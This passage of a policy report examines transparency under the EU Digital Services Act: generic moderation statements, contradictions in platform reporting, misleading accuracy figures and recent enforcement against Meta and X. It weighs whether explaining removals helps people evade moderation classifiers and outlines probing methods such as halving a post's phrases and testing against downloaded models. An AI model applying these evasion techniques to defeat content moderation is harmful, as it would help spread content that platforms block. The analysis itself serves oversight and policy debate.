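Online platforms must also send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to the DSA Transparency Database, which the Commission publishes. The database doesn't include the moderated posts, so researchers can examine the explanations but can't check whether they are correct.

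*Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, Van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 131 million early statements. Google Shopping used the same standard text in the field for the facts of the case in 99.5% of its statements, and TikTok used a shorter one in 98.5%. Facebook and Instagram used only two sentences in that field, one to state that content violated the terms of use and one to state that an account did. Facebook always cited the same section of its terms as the contractual ground. The optional link to the rule or law was missing from 99.9% of statements, and *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) found that it was still rarely filled in.

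AliExpress gave some sellers more detailed explanations, such as that they had selected the wrong brand name or that a product looked too much like another company's. A seller can use this information to correct an honest mistake or to disguise a fake.

Kaushal and colleagues also found that 99.8% of statements cited the platform's own terms rather than a law. Ranucci and colleagues treat this figure as evidence of catch-all reporting, but a decision based on a platform's terms can still name a specific rule. TikTok, for instance, cited harassment and bullying as the ground for about a third of the decisions it made under its terms.

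Ranucci and colleagues have better evidence in the design of the database. Platforms must choose one of 17 categories, and the one for other violations of a platform's terms includes entries for nudity and age restrictions that overlap with more specific categories. Every banned post violates the platform's terms, so platforms can always correctly choose this vague category. Ranucci and colleagues also cite *Big data, small answers* (Groesch, Birrer and colleagues, 2025), which found that nearly half of the platforms examined gave no meaningful information beyond the compulsory category.

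These studies examined what platforms sent to the database. The notice a user sees may be more specific, and it normally identifies the post.

The records also contradict platforms' own reports. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the two sources for eight platforms in the second half of 2025, after the EU had introduced standard templates for the reports. X reported taking 20.87 million actions on its own initiative under its terms, but the database contained none of them. YouTube reported 29.95 million such actions against users' content, and the database contained 0.17 million. The spam exception could explain part of these gaps, but Trujillo and colleagues could not establish the causes from the data.

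Information about automation was also unreliable. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked no statements as fully automated. X marked almost all of its statements as involving no automation, although it had usually acted on the day the content appeared.

### Accuracy figures that hide the misses

Trujillo and colleagues also collected the error measures that platforms reported about themselves:

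| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, users' content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, adverts | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% |

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. When violations are rare, it mostly measures how often a classifier allows permitted posts. YouTube's figures for users' content imply that about 1% of the items broke the rules, so a program that never flagged anything would have been just as accurate.

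Snapchat's figures for accuracy, precision and recall can't all come from the same set of posts, because that precision and recall would require an accuracy of at least 88%, which is higher than Snapchat reported. Trujillo and colleagues question whether YouTube's two sets of figures are comparable.

An evader gains little from these averages, which suggest that Facebook misses about half of violations but don't show which ones. Results by language could reveal a poorly protected language, but the evader would still have to write in one that the intended audience reads.

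### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The Commission's recent cases have mostly concerned related duties. In October 2025, it preliminarily found that Meta did not give people an effective way to challenge moderation decisions (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). On 30 November 2026, it made Meta's promises to fix this legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Meta also agreed to make its tool for reporting illegal content reachable in two clicks instead of 11 to 20 (The Brussels Times, *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*, 2026).

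Three days later, the European Commission accused Meta of doing too little about scam adverts, which had appeared on users' screens in the EU billions of times. Its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) criticises the company for failing to introduce or adapt measures against fake accounts that post such adverts in bulk, often automatically. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Platforms therefore have to explain their decisions while keeping up with people who might exploit the explanations.

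### Do explanations help evaders?

The case for keeping the reasons for removals secret holds only if a notice reveals the rule, an evader can use that information, and the evader could not have learned it another way.

"The rule" could mean the written policy or the classifier's threshold. The policy is already public, because Article 14 requires platforms to publish their restrictions in clear language. An evader wants to know which wordings score below the threshold, and a policy category reveals far less about that than a highlighted phrase or a score would. The law clearly requires only the policy ground and an explanation, and many early statements barely provided those.

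How much a notice helps an evader depends on the same distinction. Suppose a post contains 16 phrases and the classifier blocks it because of one. A poster who gets no reason can resubmit half the phrases, see whether they pass, and keep halving the set that could contain the blocked phrase.

| Feedback | Posts needed to find the phrase, including the original |
|---|---|
| Highlighted phrase | 1 |
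| Category that leaves four possible phrases | 3 |
| Removal without a reason | 5 |

Knowing the category saves the attacker two posts, and knowing the highlighted phrase saves four. That matters if the attacker loses an account for each blocked post, but otherwise the gain is small. Modern classifiers often judge the whole text, so no single phrase may be responsible for a removal. An explanation of why the meaning breaks a rule could then be more useful to the attacker. EvoHarmBench used such explanations in its rewriting loop, though it's unclear how much they helped.

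The third premise is the weakest, because withholding the reason for a removal gives a classifier little protection if the poster can see that the post has gone. Lowd and Meek's method for beating spam filters required only information about whether each message had passed. Attackers can also practise on a moderation model they have downloaded.

Demotion differs from removal because a poster who gets no notice can only guess why a post has few viewers. Article 17 requires the platform to tell the poster clearly that it intervened, and possibly that a classifier made the decision. The law therefore helps evaders most when it stops platforms from restricting content secretly. Platforms may still secretly restrict commercial spammers, but not an organised group spreading hate.

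### What secrecy costs everyone else

When a platform removes a post that quotes a threat to condemn it, the user can appeal effectively if the notice explains that the platform took the quotation for a threat. A notice that cites only a section of the terms gives the user nothing to answer. Kaushal and colleagues likewise conclude that generic statements may not let users identify which part of a post was at fault or make a good case on appeal.

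Withholding the reasons for a removal can hurt ordinary users more than attackers. An attacker with many accounts can experiment to learn what the notice omits, while an ordinary user has one account and may lose it by trying repeatedly.

Outsiders also need the information to find errors. Truong and colleagues used the database to estimate how long illegal posts stay up, and Trujillo and colleagues could find contradictions only because platforms had to report the same activity twice.

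A defence that depends on secrecy stops working once someone probes it, and the Twitch audit suggests that this can take very little probing. Secrecy can still delay less determined people, and the known attempts to fool Facebook's meme reader came after press coverage of it. But a platform can't count on that delay when attackers can automate the probing.

### Coarser notices, delays and vetted researchers

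A platform could name the rule and briefly explain the decision in its first notice, then identify the exact passage only if the user appeals. Under Article 20, suitably qualified staff must supervise decisions on appeals, which can't be fully automated. An attacker who wanted the extra detail would have to appeal each test post, showing it to the people most likely to recognise the pattern. The first notice would still have to be specific enough for the user to appeal, and reviewers would have more work.

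Delaying the notice is less promising. Article 17 applies from the date of the restriction at the latest, which may allow a delay of hours but not weeks. A delay also achieves nothing if the attacker can check from a second account whether the post has disappeared.

Article 40 offers a way to examine classifiers without making the details public. Researchers can apply for data from very large platforms if they belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interests in the work and can keep the data secure. A platform can ask the national regulator to change a request if access would create significant security weaknesses or expose trade secrets, but it must propose another way to provide suitable data. A similar rule lets platforms leave sensitive details out of their published risk assessments and audit reports. Article 17 has no such general exception for security.

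*Seeing in the dark* argues for broad access to data on how a whole platform works, because researchers who have seen little of a system may not know what to request. For classifiers, the data could include a sample of posts with their scores and final decisions, which would let researchers measure missed violations and false positives. Publishing the findings could also help evaders, so a platform might need time to fix a weakness before the details appear.

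Researchers have had difficulty getting access even to public data from the platforms. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok were not giving them adequate access to such data. It had also found X in breach of the law, and in July 2026 it accepted the company's plan to improve transparency and researchers' access, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). Better access could expose errors that affect thousands of people, but a person whose post was removed would still need an explanation from the platform.
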